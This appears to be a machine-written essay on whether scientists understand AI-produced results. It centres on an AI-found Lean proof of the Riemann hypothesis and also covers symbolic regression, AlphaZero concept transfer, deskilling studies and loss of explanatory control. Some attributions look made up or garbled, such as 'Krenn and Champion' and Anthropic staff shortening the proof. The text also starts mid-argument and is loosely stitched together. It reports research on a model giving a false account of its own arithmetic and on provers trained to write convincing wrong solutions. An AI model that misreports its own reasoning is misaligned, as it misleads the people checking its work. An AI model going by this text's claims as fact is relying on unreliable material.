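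In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help people reach this point. It can be a *computational microscope*, which shows people something they couldn't otherwise observe but leaves them to explain it. It can be a source of inspiration, if people find an idea in its output and develop it. Or it could be an *agent of understanding*, which grasps a theory itself and can teach it. To test for such understanding, they would have the machine teach a student, and a referee would then question the student and the machine separately. The machine would pass if the referee found their explanations equally good. Krenn and Champion concede that nobody could run this test on a large scale.

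Krenn's own work shows how the second role can succeed. In 2017 one of his programs designed a new way to entangle photons, but physicists usually needed weeks to work out why such designs worked. His group later built Theseus, a program that represents an optical experiment as a graph, with points for the paths photons take and lines for the sources that produce them in pairs. Theseus deletes every line the experiment doesn't need. The group once asked it for a way to produce entangled pairs of two-state particles together with a signal that the attempt had worked. They saw at once from the pruned graph why the solution worked, and extended it to particles with more than two states. This is the developers' own account, but it describes a demanding kind of success, because people took an idea from the machine's answer and used it on a problem they had not given the machine.

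### From 17 million lines to six pages

The obvious first step with a proof is to shorten it. This involves removing material that the main theorems never use, merging lemmas that prove nearly the same thing, and replacing long passages with theorems already in the library. Lean rechecks the code after each change and immediately catches any cut that breaks the argument. This makes it fairly safe to give the work to an AI system, as Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic did with the Riemann proof after the Lean community had certified it.

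Besides the compact version of about 76,000 lines, they released one of about 300,000 lines that they wrote to be readable. Techno-Science reports that both prove the same results as the original. A person who read 500 lines a day would need about 95 years for the original and five months for the compact version, so the compact version largely removes the problem of length. But the readable version is four times as long as the compact one, so they evidently didn't think the shortest proof was the easiest to follow.

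The next step is to find the main ideas and put them in order. Michael Rubinstein, who had also checked the code, wrote an account of the proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. Its second version, dated 22 November, runs to 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Rubinstein explains the basic argument in 15 steps, which connect the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One of the central ideas is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. As a simple example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be zero. In the proof, a much more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size leads to the estimates that put the zeros on the line 1/2.

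Other people have tried to write out the whole argument. Root.cz mentions a reconstruction of 1,687 pages and another of 1,155 pages by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. Both let readers follow the argument and compare it with the formal proof. AI did much of the writing, and no human has independently reviewed either text in full. Lean can't check ordinary prose, so a paragraph may misdescribe a correct lemma.

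The shortest account so far appeared on 2 December. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note by Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley. Holtz defines a weighted sum over certain primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³, which is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so each sampled value stands in for the numbers in between. She then proves that if the resulting average never grows faster than a certain rate, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A zero off the critical line would make the average swing upwards past that limit, and the swings still appear when the sum is sampled only at fourth powers.

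A reader of the note can therefore answer one important "what if" question by saying what would happen to this sum if the hypothesis were false. They can't say why the sum stays within the limit. That is the hardest part of the argument, and Holtz, who wrote the note with ChatGPT's help, says openly that she doesn't prove it. MeteoWeb calls the note a distillation of the discovery's logical core, which seems too generous. Mathematicians have long had conditions like hers. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about the sums of the divisors of whole numbers, but for decades nobody could prove the inequality. Holtz's condition is more useful because a checked proof of it exists, although the proof is in the Lean code and few people can follow it.

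Alpöge is also still learning parts of the argument. Hindustan Times reports that he says he isn't yet an expert in what Claude worked out. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) says the subject he has least mastered is higher-rank automorphic forms, which are highly symmetrical functions of many variables. According to MeteoWeb, he has had to go back over Claude's steps so that he could teach them in seminars.

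Alpöge does seem to understand at least one of Claude's ideas intuitively. Stepanov's argument relies on *multiplicity*, roughly how many times over a function is zero at the same point. Each theta lift in the new proof's chain imitates multiplicity, and Claude proposed a chain of length about √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. In the statement that thezvi quotes, Alpöge says that this line will make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, then asks, "what else could it be?" Someone who finds a surprising step natural in hindsight may well understand it. A good test would be to ask him what goes wrong if the chain is much shorter.

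The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." He compared it to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits and leaves the land barren. Understanding AI was more cautious, writing that the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. It also quotes Tao explaining in March that mathematicians prize the problem because they expected a solution to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Rubinstein's outline is right, the proof contains such a connection, between primes and elliptic curves. Tao's verdict may not last, but it was fair while nobody could describe that connection to a colleague.

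The method has already been extended, but this is weak evidence that anyone understands the proof. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the argument to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. Root.cz reports that the code compiles but assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that the formal versions of these theorems match the published ones. Even if they match, an extension found by AI would show that the method is flexible, and people would still have to work out why.

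### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, another attempt, made without AI, appeared online. Alessandro Maria Masullo had begun looking for a proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis nearly 12 years earlier, in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months and that they had planned another year of work on it. Conrad said that if they had stayed silent, people would have concluded that human creativity needs AI. So Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page draft on his blog and asked other mathematicians to check it.

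About eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of various AI models. He gave no details and no opinion on whether the strategy would work. The draft is unfinished. Masullo derives a formula connecting the positions of the zeros with arithmetic data, and sketches in his introduction how he hopes to get from there to the hypothesis. But on page 522 he left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu* reports that experts are fairly sceptical that the proof is correct.

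Readers of Masullo's draft know what each part is meant to achieve and on which page the argument stops, but they don't have a proof. Claude's Lean code gave readers a proof from the first day, but almost no idea of its plan. Masullo's work could still help people understand the subject, because he aimed at a wider family of functions than Alpöge's theorem covers, and a failed strategy can teach specialists why the problem is hard. But human authors can also give incorrect explanations, and readers shouldn't treat the draft as a readable version of what Claude proved.

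### A result that others have proved again

Work on the smaller result that Furman and Alpöge studied in August 2026 has progressed further. The result is that more than two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the line where all of them would lie if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. Claude is listed as the paper's author, but Furman and Alpöge take responsibility for communicating it.

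Other mathematicians soon found new proofs of the theorem. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) lists one by Lamzouri, from September, and an October preprint in which Knausgård raised the figure to 67.35%. Another proof appeared in November, in Ye's *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026). Ye bases it on two papers that are about 25 years old, one by Enrico Bombieri and the other by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu, and asks whether someone could have combined their methods 26 years before Claude.

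Tao calls this sort of work *digestion*, which Nautilus (2026) explains as absorbing a proof, simplifying it and putting it in context. To re-prove a machine's theorem by known methods, a mathematician identifies what the argument needs, looks for older results that supply it, and writes a new proof that doesn't refer to the machine's. If this works, specialists who know the older papers can understand the theorem without learning a new theory. The mathematicians who wrote the new proofs may have used AI too, so the papers alone don't show how much any person understands. Still, only someone who sees where the August result fits could have thought of Ye's question.

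The full Riemann proof will be harder to digest in this way. The August theorem was close to methods that were already decades old, while Claude's proof of the full hypothesis draws on several large areas of mathematics. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, expects that Alpöge and others will need a lot of time to turn the proof into mathematics that people can read.

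### Fitting a formula to a network

Researchers can look for a short formula that gives nearly the same results as a trained network. The usual method is *symbolic regression*. A program starts with many small random formulas built from the input variables, constants and operations such as addition and division. It measures how well each one matches the data, keeps the better ones, and makes new formulas by changing or combining them. After many rounds it returns the most accurate formula of each length, and the researchers usually choose the one beyond which extra length barely reduces the error.

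There are too many formulas to try when the search is applied to a whole network with hundreds of inputs. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Miles Cranmer and colleagues got around this by building a network from separate parts. One part calculated how the objects in each pair affect each other, and another combined these effects. They trained the first part to pass as few numbers as possible to the second, then fitted a formula to each part separately.

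They tried this on a simulation of dark matter, where the network used nearby clumps of matter to estimate how densely matter gathers around a point. The search produced a new formula. On data like the training data, the formula was less accurate than the network, with an average error of 0.081 compared with about 0.063. On denser regions, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, the network's error rose to 0.142, but the formula's rose only to 0.089. A short formula is less able to fit accidents of the training data, and this one seems to have captured a more general pattern than the network did.

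Formula searches also failed on Vafa and colleagues' model of planetary orbits, producing a different false law of gravity for each sample. Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had more success with 30 years of data on the Sun, planets and large moons. Their network learned the masses from the data, and their search recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network, along with the assumption that physical laws are the same in every place and direction, so the search only had to find the law of gravitation. This is good evidence that the method works when people already know most of the theory, but weaker evidence for cases where they don't.

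Even an accurate short formula may explain nothing. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, point out that x = y·z is not a scientific theory until someone says what x, y and z stand for. If y is a combination of twenty measurements with no name or known role, a physicist can calculate with the formula but has nothing to reason about.

A study of dusty plasma, an ionised gas containing small charged particles, avoided that problem by design. Wentao Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, filmed the particles in three dimensions and trained a network on their motion. They gave the network separate parts for drag, forces from the surroundings and forces between particles, so they knew what each part represented before training. The network accounted for more than 99% of the variation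 in the forces. As a check, they used the network to work out each particle's mass in two different ways, and the answers agreed.

They then used the learned forces to measure the particles' electric charge. Theorists had commonly assumed that charge grows in proportion to a particle's radius, but the measurements deviated from this by an amount that depended on conditions in the gas. The distance over which the force fades also depended on the particle's size, contrary to another common assumption. In Krenn's terms, the network was a microscope. With it, the physicists found a fact that they could state in their own vocabulary and that contradicted their theory, but they still had to work out why it was true.

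### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A network may rely on an idea that nobody has a word for, so there is no variable to put in a formula. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in DeepMind's chess program and tried to teach them to people.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers z, along the line of play it rated best and along lines it rated worse. They then looked for a *direction* in this activity, meaning a set of weights v such that the weighted sum v·z was higher along the best line than along the others. They treated each direction they found as a candidate concept, and they wanted as many of its weights as possible to be zero so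 that it would pick out something specific.

Most candidate concepts were not useful for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also compared AlphaZero's games with strong human players' games, and discarded concepts that the human games could account for just as well.

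In the final experiment, four leading grandmasters looked for the best move in positions that illustrated several concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers didn't explain the concepts in words. All four players scored higher on the new positions than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

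Each player saw only 12 to 16 positions in a phase, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still improve about 6% of the time (½⁴). The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions for the same length of time. Such a group might also have improved, by getting used to the style of the puzzles. The result is encouraging evidence that top players can learn something from a network's internal concepts, but it can't show how large the effect is, how long it lasts, or whether weaker players would benefit.

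The experiment did include the first of the three tasks, since the players had to find AlphaZero's moves without its help. But they didn't have to answer "what if" questions, such as whether the same move would still be right with one pawn on a different square. A player can also learn to recognise a type of position without being able to say why a particular move is good there. That may be enough to win at chess, but a biologist who had learned to recognise promising proteins this way would struggle to defend her choice to a colleague.

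Biologists have begun to use similar methods. In *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou (2025) studied ESM-2, a network that learned about proteins by filling in missing amino acids. They trained a second network to rewrite ESM-2's internal activity as a combination of a few *features* from a very long list, then looked at which proteins activated each feature. In a single layer, up to about 2,500 features matched concepts biologists already use, such as binding sites, compared with fewer than 50 of the layer's original units. One feature, which responds to a known pattern of amino acids, was active for a protein whose database entry didn't mention the pattern. They confirmed in another database that the protein has it.

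Any new concept would be among the features that match nothing known, but these are also the hardest to interpret. Simon and Zou had a language model describe a sample of features from examples, and found that it could often use its descriptions to predict which other proteins would activate them. This is the right kind of test, but biologists would have a new concept only once they could use a description to make such predictions themselves. An experiment on the proteins would still have to show that the feature it describes corresponds to something real.

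### Explanations written by AI

Asking an AI system to explain a result is much easier than the other methods here, and it is the only one that aims at Krenn's third role. Kaiser and colleagues think people needn't look inside the machine for this. A scientist who proposes a theory doesn't have to submit measurements of her brain activity, and they would judge an AI system's theory by whether others can understand and test it.

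That is right for an explanation of the world but wrong for an explanation of why a model gave a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), for example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

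The school method correctly explains why 36 + 59 = 95, but it is a false account of what Claude did. Someone who believed it would expect Claude to make the mistakes a child makes, such as forgetting to carry, and would look for errors in the wrong places. For a proof, this difference hardly matters, because mathematicians want to know why the theorem is true and can ignore how Claude found it. For a diagnosis or a predicted protein structure, people often need to know both why the result is true and how the model reached it.

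One way to test an explanation of a model's answer is to change the factor it cites. Suppose an AI system gives the plausible explanation that AlphaFold 3 places the molecule ATP where it does in the enzyme CDK2 because of the contacts between ATP and the surrounding amino acids. When Masters, Mahmoud and Lill removed most of those contacts, the program still mostly put ATP in the same place, so the contacts can't be the whole basis of the prediction. The tester should also change something that is irrelevant according to the explanation and check whether the answer stays the same. These tests don't require access to the model's internals, but they can miss a factor that nobody thought to change.

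Developers can also train a model to give answers that are easier to follow, but it may then get fewer of them right. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured this trade-off in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but people with limited time to check its solutions made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them as before.

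The researchers then set up a game in which a large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, judged whether they were correct. In some rounds the prover had to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer, and the researchers kept retraining the verifier to catch these. In the other rounds, the prover earned a reward only for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. Over several rounds, its solutions became easier for people to check too, even though no person had taken part in the training. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone.

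The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, and school problems are very different from research problems, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of that loss. But its cause is more general, because a prover that gets no credit for a correct solution the verifier can't follow will learn to avoid such solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model only to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that people can check.

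Work on the Riemann proof has followed roughly that order. Claude was free to find any argument, however ugly, and the shortening and explaining began only after Lean's checkers had accepted it. Lean also checked the shorter formal versions, so shortening the proof did not put its accuracy at risk, but Lean does not check the prose accounts. A mathematician who only reads one of these accounts to the end and finds every page convincing may have learned only that the AI writes well. She can instead close it, try to rebuild a step from memory, and compare her version with the Lean code.

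## How a field loses explanatory control, and how to see it

When a mathematician rebuilds a step of the Riemann proof from memory, she also helps her field keep explanatory control, which is its ability to explain, correct and direct its own work. A field can lose this ability without anyone deciding to give it up. A laboratory uses a prediction because it works, a supervisor lets a student hand the dull part of an analysis to a program, and a funder prefers projects that suit the available tools. The loss may show up only in figures for the whole field.

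### A growing backlog

A field falls behind if results arrive faster than people can explain them. OpenAI's release of October 2026 contained about 700 significant results. Nobody knows how quickly mathematicians can explain such results, so the following rates are invented. If they explain 20 a month, 700 results take them 35 months. If another 700 results arrive every six months, 580 of the first 700 are still unexplained when the second release comes, and the backlog rises to 1,280. After five years, mathematicians would have explained 1,200 of 7,000 results. To keep up, they would have to explain about 117 a month.

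Heidari and Mohseni suggest using the gap between verified and understood findings as an indicator of how much a field depends on AI, and they leave each field to decide how large a gap to accept. But a simple count of unexplained results can mislead. One new idea may explain fifty results, and many results may never matter enough for anyone to need an explanation. People also tend to explain the easy results first, so the remaining ones may take longer than the average so far.

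Large numbers of papers caused trouble before AI systems wrote any. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that published more papers a year, citations went disproportionately to already well-known papers, and new papers were less likely to become widely cited. Citations are only a rough measure of attention, but the finding suggests that there is a limit to how fast researchers can absorb new ideas.

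### Skills that nobody passes on

Explaining results takes skills that scientists learn mostly by doing research under supervision, including tedious work they could now leave to AI. Jeannot (2026) warns in *The Industrialization of Research* that if a system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities may hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Output would rise at first, but eventually too few people would know enough to correct the systems. Jeannot supports this with an analogy to the loss of craft skills in the Industrial Revolution, not with measurements.

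Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, tested a small part of the worry in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. A random half could use an AI assistant capable of writing complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, then took a quiz without AI.

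The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010). The paper calls this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. They were not significantly faster either, but all of them finished the second program, while 4 of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. If so, the skill that suffered most is one people need to correct a machine's work.

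Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who let it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who only asked it about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65% and took only two and a half minutes longer. Two others had it write the code, then asked it how the code worked, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions.

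The study also measured what people learned about one tool in about an hour, so it can't show whether the programmers with AI would have caught up after a month, or what happens to a scientist over a five-year doctorate. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes *deskilling*, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from *never-skilling*, in which a novice never becomes good. The study concerns never-skilling, which is the more serious problem for a field's future because experts may regain a lost skill with practice, but a generation that never learned it has no skill to recover or teach.

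The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced a program that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

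The study had no comparison group, so changes in the season or the kinds of patient might explain some of the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, advised against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance would also tend to produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three.

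A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI program, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors found one in 39.5% of patients while they had the program, up from 31.9% before. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, they found no clear sign that these doctors had kept the gain or lost any skill. But some of these doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small lasting effect.

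The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the program is gone. This is reassuring for a field that sometimes works without AI, but in a field that always uses it, the deskilling would last indefinitely and nobody would see it until the system failed.

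### Crowding around the data

A field also needs to be able to ask new questions. The largest study of how AI affects the range of questions scientists ask is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to classify papers by whether they use AI methods, and checked its classifications against experts' judgements. They identified about 311,000 papers that use AI, or 0.75% of the total.

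To measure the range of topics, they used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how far the points spread in samples of papers with and without AI. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues also looked at papers that cite the same earlier work. If that work used AI, the later papers cited each other 22% less often than if it hadn't. Many researchers seem to build on the same popular result without responding to one another, and some end up doing nearly the same work. Individual researchers still have good reason to use AI. Scientists who used it published about three times as many papers a year as others, received nearly five times as many citations, and became team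 leaders 1.37 years earlier.

The headline figure of 4.63% compares papers that use AI with papers that don't. It doesn't show that science as a whole now covers 4.63% fewer topics, which would hardly be possible when fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI. If the AI papers were added to other research instead of replacing it, the overall range may not have shrunk at all. Papers with similar methods also use similar words, which could account for part of their closeness. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and most of their evidence predates large language models.

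The likely cause is more worrying than the size of the effect. AI papers tended to cluster where data was available, almost regardless of a topic's popularity or funding priority. Questions about how natural phenomena began often have little data, so they may be neglected however important they are. Funders could look for this by checking whether new projects increasingly concern subjects that already have large datasets.

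The same study has data relevant to Jeannot's fear about students. Teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The gap was much smaller for established scientists, with 3.58 in teams that used AI and 4.01 in the others. But junior scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to lead a team. Fewer juniors per team could mean that fewer scientists are being trained, or just that there are more teams and they are smaller, so a field would have to count the people it trains to tell the difference.

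The crowding has one advantage for a field with a backlog. The most-cited 22% of the AI papers received 80% of the citations. If machine-made results followed a similar pattern, mathematicians who explained the 155 most-used results out of 700 would cover most of the later work that relied on any of the 700. At 20 a month, that would take about eight months, compared with 35 for the full set, if they could tell early which results others would use.

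### Who checks the work, and who owns the tools

If an AI system proposes a result, and the same system or one that shares its errors checks and explains it, nobody may be able to find a mistake. Lean's checkers, whose rules people wrote, avoid this problem, but the AI-assisted prose accounts of the Riemann proof are more vulnerable to it.

Heidari and Mohseni disclose that Claude drafted parts of their paper and that they asked ChatGPT for an independent review. Claude also identified four of the paper's main objections, but the last objection, that science has always been losing understanding, came from people at a lunch seminar. This is only an anecdote, and a different prompt might have produced the same objection. But it illustrates a measure that a field could track, the number of results checked at least once by people or by a method that doesn't depend on a similar AI system.

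Ownership affects whether such checks are possible. Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 but didn't release the code until that November, and then for academic use. Until then, other researchers could use the program only through a website that limited daily predictions. They could test its predictions but couldn't examine how it made them. Outsiders can check the proofs in OpenAI's October manuscripts but can't run the unreleased model that found them.

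Owners can also influence which questions scientists ask. Heidari and Mohseni point out that if a few companies supply the systems, their design choices will make some questions easier to pursue than others. Governments can have a similar influence. Jeannot discusses the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by making AI central to research. He argues that national security and industrial competition shape its priorities more than scientists do. Scientists have always depended on funders and instrument makers, and neither paper measures whether dependence on AI companies is worse. One way to find out would be to estimate how much of a field's current work could continue if its main supplier withdrew a model.

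### Thinking one understands

A field may not notice that it is losing control if its members overestimate what they understand. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and the psychologist M. J. Crockett (2024) describe this danger in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They name three illusions:

- The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. A biologist who can get an accurate prediction for any protein may feel that she knows how proteins fold.
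- The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is the belief that one is considering every hypothesis that could be tested, when one is considering only those that AI tools can test.
- The *illusion of objectivity* is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

These illusions can arise even when the AI makes no mistakes. Messeri and Crockett expect them to be most dangerous in what they call scientific *monocultures*, where one set of methods and viewpoints crowds out the others. Few people are then left to ask the questions that would expose the illusions.

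Psychologists have shown that people overestimate how well they understand how things work, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how the devices work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told people about invented natural phenomena. Those who read that scientists had explained a phenomenon said they understood it somewhat better, even though they hadn't seen the explanation. People who hear that an AI system has solved a problem might react the same way, but these experiments didn't involve AI or test scientists.

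Shen and Tamkin's programmers provide more direct but mixed evidence. Those with the AI assistant rated their own learning lower than the others rated theirs, so they weren't simply fooled. But they gave these ratings after the quiz, which may have shown them how little they knew, much as writing an explanation did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. Asking them before the quiz as well would have tested the illusion better.

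Hao and colleagues provide half of the evidence for the illusion of exploratory breadth, because they show that AI papers cover a narrower range but not that the scientists who wrote them believed the range was complete. The illusion of objectivity seems to have even less direct support from studies of working scientists. Messeri and Crockett's account is therefore a plausible hypothesis with one well-tested part, and researchers could test the rest fairly easily by asking scientists what they think they understand and then questioning them about it.

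### Does opacity matter only for a few goals?

Emanuele Ratti, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, thinks that fears of losing control are exaggerated. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he adapts an idea from the debate about who is responsible for autonomous weapons. He says scientists have *epistemic control* over a method to the extent that it meets two conditions. *Tracking* means that the method responds to the standards of their field, and *tracing* means that at least one scientist can follow how it reaches its outcome. Biologists who copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, for example, have a great deal of control because they can compare each step with accepted benchmarks and use those steps to explain the outcome.

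Ratti agrees that opacity reduces control when scientists want an explanation. Cancer biologists often look for a mechanism, an account of which molecules act on which others and how they are organised. A model that predicts well may use so many features that nobody can turn it into such an account. But if the biologists want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's types with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the model sorts them. Ratti concludes that opacity harms control only for "a narrow set of scientific goals".

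He also points out that an opaque network is only part of a larger system that people design. Scientists choose the training data, and may have to decide whether to include incomplete records from a poor district so that its patients are represented. They also decide how to score the model, including which errors to penalise most. Anyone who looks only at the network's weights will overlook these forms of control.

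Ratti is right about sorting tumours, and the astronomers who confirmed by eye the asteroid trails a network had found had the same kind of control. But explanation is hardly a narrow goal, since Ratti himself writes that molecular biologists see mechanistic explanations as the goal of their discipline. Explanations also help when a model goes wrong. A classifier might recognise tumours by a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, a type of error Ratti mentions. Comparing its output with laboratory results could show that it fails on images from other hospitals, but someone would still have to work out why before fixing it.

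Ratti's argument about design choices depends on who makes them. Scientists who train their own network decide how to score it, but those who use a company's model must accept decisions the company may not have published. He also notes that developers are automating some of these choices, such as which features of the data a model should use.

Ratti's later concession matters more than his objection. He says that because machine learning is good at prediction and classification, using it pushes biologists towards those aims and away from explaining mechanisms. He adds that excitement about the tools can hide this shift, although he thinks every scientific method has some influence of this kind. Biologists could therefore fully control every classification they make and still gradually lose the ability to choose what their field is trying to find out. Ratti defines control in terms of particular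 methods and projects, so his definition doesn't easily capture this loss, but it is part of losing explanatory control.

### Has science always lost understanding?

The objection from the lunch seminar is harder to dismiss. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. Science has flourished anyway, so losing more explanatory control might not matter.

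Heidari and Mohseni reply that when scientists stopped doing something themselves, the understanding usually passed to other people. A biologist who can't derive a statistical test can ask a statistician. But AI can take over a task without anyone still understanding how it's done. Earlier tools also automated only single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can judge them too.

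The history of scurvy shows what can happen when people rely on a result that nobody understands. In 1795 the Royal Navy began routinely issuing lemon juice to its sailors, and scurvy nearly disappeared from its ships. Nobody knew which substance in the juice prevented the disease, and scientists identified vitamin C only around 1930. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin. By then steamships had shortened voyages so much that sailors seldom went without fresh food for long, so nobody noticed that the new juice barely worked. When a British Arctic expedition of 1875 took lime juice and suffered badly from scurvy, some doctors began to doubt that juice had ever prevented it.

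The navy lost control of a verified result because no one could tell whether limes were an adequate substitute for lemons. This supports Heidari and Mohseni's view that a loss is much more dangerous when no person has the explanation. It also shows that such losses predate AI and that science can recover from them, though in this case recovery took more than half a century.

Their reply allows for people still knowing how to do some of the tasks they give to AI. Many mathematicians, for example, can still do the routine calculations they now leave to a program. For each task, a field could check whether the understanding has passed to someone else by trying to name people who can still do the task and judge the result. If the only people it can name are about to retire, the field risks losing that understanding. If it can't name anyone, the comparison with statistical software no longer holds.

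### What a field could measure

Researchers could detect a possible loss of skill in colonoscopy because doctors already recorded what they found. Pedersen and colleagues took their data from Gastronet, a national register in Norway. Most research fields have no comparable record of what their members can do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the general problem that no current source of data shows whether large numbers of people are learning new skills. Companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but show only how they use skills they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether people are learning new skills, but only for small groups.

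The table lists indicators that would reveal each kind of loss. Where an indicator is marked as apparently unmeasured, a small unpublished effort to measure it may still exist.

| Kind of loss | What to measure | Who measures it now |
|---|---|---|
| Growing backlog | The share of verified results that some specialist can explain, and how long the others have waited | Apparently nobody |
| Missing skills | How well newly trained researchers work without AI, compared with earlier groups | Some hospitals track unaided performance, and experimenters test small groups, but nobody appears to track a whole research field |
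| Narrowing topics | How widely papers spread across topics, and how often related papers cite each other | Hao and colleagues have done it for papers up to 2025, but no field appears to do it routinely |
| Checks by similar systems | The share of results with at least one check by people or by a different kind of method | Apparently nobody |
| Dependence on owners | The share of current work that could continue if the main supplier withdrew its model | Apparently nobody |
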